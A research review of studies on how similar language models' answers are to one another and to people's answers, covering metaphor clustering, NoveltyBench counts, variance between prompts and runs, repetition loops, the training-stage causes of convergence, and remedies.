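Schaeffer and colleagues got the figure for different ideas by sorting the original study's answers by idea. Two answers with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, typically score about 0.7. Because answers to the same request are similar even when their ideas differ, comparing them with unrelated text makes models look more repetitive than they are. But the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

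In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models are asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 81% of their 750 answers compared time to a river, with the rest spread across many rare alternatives. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so it is a poor guide to how repetitive models are in general.

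Davey and colleagues compare models with people, which the original study did not do. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because one person asked the same question 50 times would remember the earlier answers. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, in which some small models wrote incoherent text that looked varied.

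The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could have distorted the scores. So the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and measured shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings. Answers from one model still overlapped about twice as much as answers from different people (0.27 compared with 0.13). Like *Artificial Hivemind*, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports this pattern. It cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in structure.

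Different models sometimes produce the same text. Two versions of Qwen both gave the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be one if the models were completely distinct and, by Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation, about 22 if they were indistinguishable, so the models overlap only partly.

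Models can also differ greatly in style. Rudnicka and Juzek had models write about health misinformation from the same prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

### How many different answers models give

NoveltyBench (Zhang et al., 2025) measured how many different answers 20 models gave to each of 1,100 requests, counting equivalent answers as one. Out of ten answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different ones on average, Gemini 2.0 Pro gave 2.3 and GPT-4o gave 2.9. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper, while eight people each named a different car.

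Larger models often gave fewer different answers than smaller ones in the same family. The smallest Gemma 2 model averaged 5.7 different answers, the middle one 3.3 and the largest 3.0. Similarly, Davey and colleagues found a larger gap between models and people in languages that a model translated well. This may be partly because weak models make more mistakes, and an incoherent answer rarely matches another.

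These models are now old, so the exact counts are weak evidence about current ones. The newer similarity results show no sign that the problem has gone away, but they don't cover the commercial models released since early 2026.

### Prompt, model or run

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They ran ten prompts 100 times on each model, for 12,000 answers in all. A program scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5 and counted them. The table shows how much of the variance came from each source. (The 11% for combinations is what remains after subtracting the other three shares.)

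| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

Suppose a tester has ten calls to spend on one model and wants its average over prompts like these. The model share then drops out. With K prompts and R runs of each, the remaining error variance for originality is proportional to

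(36 + 12) / K + 11 / (K × R)

Running one prompt ten times gives a squared standard error of 49. Running ten prompts once each gives 5.9, which cuts the standard error by about 65%. For the number of ideas, the cut is about 49%. New prompts are the better use of calls in both cases, even though differences between repeated runs account for a third of the variance in the number of ideas.

However, most of the 36% comes from changes in strategy rather than rewording. Five of the ten prompts used a different strategy, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or asking it to avoid generic ideas. Four others made minor changes to the original prompt's wording, format, order or spelling, and their originality scores were about the same as the original's. An ordinary rewording may therefore add little more variation in originality than another run of the same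 prompt. Using a new phrasing for each call is still sensible, because it costs no more and prevents one unusual phrasing from skewing all the results.

Repeated runs are the right way to test one fixed prompt or to find out how good its best answers are. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs for the second purpose. A kind of answer that appears in 1% of runs has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

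The study used only one task, and its scoring program tended to favour longer ideas. The study's percentages also measure variation in scores, not in the ideas themselves. Ten different lists with the same originality score would add nothing to the variance, so the 11% for repeated runs doesn't show that the models kept repeating the same ideas.

### Loops and runaway answers

Some models get stuck repeating a word or sentence, which is a more obvious failure than giving similar answers. Rudnicka and Juzek found almost no such loops for most models and topics. The main exception was Mistral, which had loops in 12% to 14% of its texts on health misinformation.

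Loops can be too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues estimated their probability in steps, using the nearly meaningless strings described earlier. They sent a model 1,000 strings and kept the 10% that produced the most repetitive answers. They then generated variations of those strings that did at least as badly, and again kept the worst 10%. For Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models they tested, they did this three times with one set of strings. By then, 88% of the answers were repetitive enough to count as degenerate, so the estimated probability for the original strings was

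0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.0009, or about 0.09%

The estimate for Qwen3.8-27B was 5% with strings built from a different model's vocabulary. On those strings, the ten open models ranged from 0.6% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. These figures are useful for comparing models on the same strings, but they don't show how often users will see a loop. Few people send such strings, and the open models ran without random sampling, which can make loops more likely.

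The researchers measured only length for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At high reasoning settings, about 1.3% of strings led GPT-5.4 to produce at least 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit, so the user would have received no answer. The test can't show whether that reasoning was repetitive.

### Why answers are so similar

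Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining). They then train it on example requests and answers (instruction tuning), and later reward the kinds of answers that people prefer (preference training). Researchers often blame these last two stages for the loss of variety, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites work in which each stage reduced variety further.

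Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured the similarity of answers from four open models after each training stage. Average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests after instruction tuning, and the later stages, including preference training, raised it only modestly.

They then tested whether instruction tuning creates favourite answers or reveals ones the model already had. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained, and trained it on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics tested afterwards. The model still had clear favourites for four of the five topics, such as comparing time to a river.

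Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it compared the topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't adopt it. Changing the model's answers about time took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor. This is good evidence that the favourites come from pretraining, at least for metaphors in one small model. Why one comparison becomes the favourite is less clear, because its frequency in the pretraining text didn't predict this on its own.

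Another proposed cause is that raters prefer familiar text, which preference training would then reward. This would mainly explain the modest rise that comes after instruction tuning, unless the example answers used in that tuning came from a model that had already had preference training.

The ratings in *Artificial Hivemind* are only indirect evidence on this point. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. Automatic scores matched people's average ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that automatic scores may therefore push training towards one of several equally good answers. But some drop in correlation is expected when answers barely differ in quality. The analysis also compares automatic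 scores with average ratings, so it doesn't establish whether people's preferences vary more than automatic scores do, or whether people prefer familiar text.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may agree because they share training data or because some learned from text generated by other models, but didn't test either explanation. Models could also learn the same common answers independently from human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so may just be copying a human habit.

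### Remedies that help with diagnosis

Testing a remedy can also help to show where the sameness comes from.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Reword the request | Similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.78 |
| Raise the temperature to 2, with a filter | 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8 |
| Use a different model | Similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.75 |
| Ask for originality | The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers |
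| Ask for a different answer in the same conversation | Models gave about as many different answers as a group of eight people |

Jiang and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 requests and collected 20 answers to every version from 42 models. Similarity fell only slightly, which suggests that the original wording caused little of the sameness. Zhang and colleagues also found that paraphrasing helped only slightly.

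The test at temperature 2 used min-p sampling, which removes tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one. This keeps the text coherent but also undoes part of the effect of the higher temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found that min-p did not increase variety, so its failure to do so in this test is weak evidence that other sampling methods would fail too.

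**Asking for originality.** Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for more unusual metaphors, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The strongest prompts made the favourite idea less common, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

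When Zhang and colleagues repeated a question with the model's earlier answers still in the conversation, eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro were about as varied as answers from eight people. So the models could give other answers, even though separate runs kept producing the same few.

**Asking for several answers with probabilities.** The model lists several answers at once and estimates how likely each one is. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this among the prompting methods that earlier work found to increase variety. A tester can compare the list with separate runs. Suppose a model lists ten good bakery names and gives the most likely one a probability of 20%, but produces that name in 18 of 20 separate runs. The model can produce alternatives but rarely does so when asked for a single name. If the ten names are all near-copies, more runs are unlikely to add much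 variety. The separate runs are still needed, because the stated probabilities may not match how often the model gives each answer.

### When similar answers are a good thing

Many users want consistency. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of healthcare and legal help, where people rely on getting the correct answer every time. A model that gives the same sound recommendation in all 20 runs may be more useful than one that gives 20 different recommendations, some of them bad.

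People also give common answers, especially when a request has an obvious one. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of completing "as busy as a". They tried to collect human answers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Davey and colleagues found that people's answers are more varied than models' on average, but they had only about three human answers per request, which is too few to show whether people have favourites as dominant as the river metaphor.

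Davey and colleagues nevertheless defend comparing one model with many people. Most people hear from many others, but they may all consult the same model, so an answer that is reasonable for each user could still make their ideas more alike.
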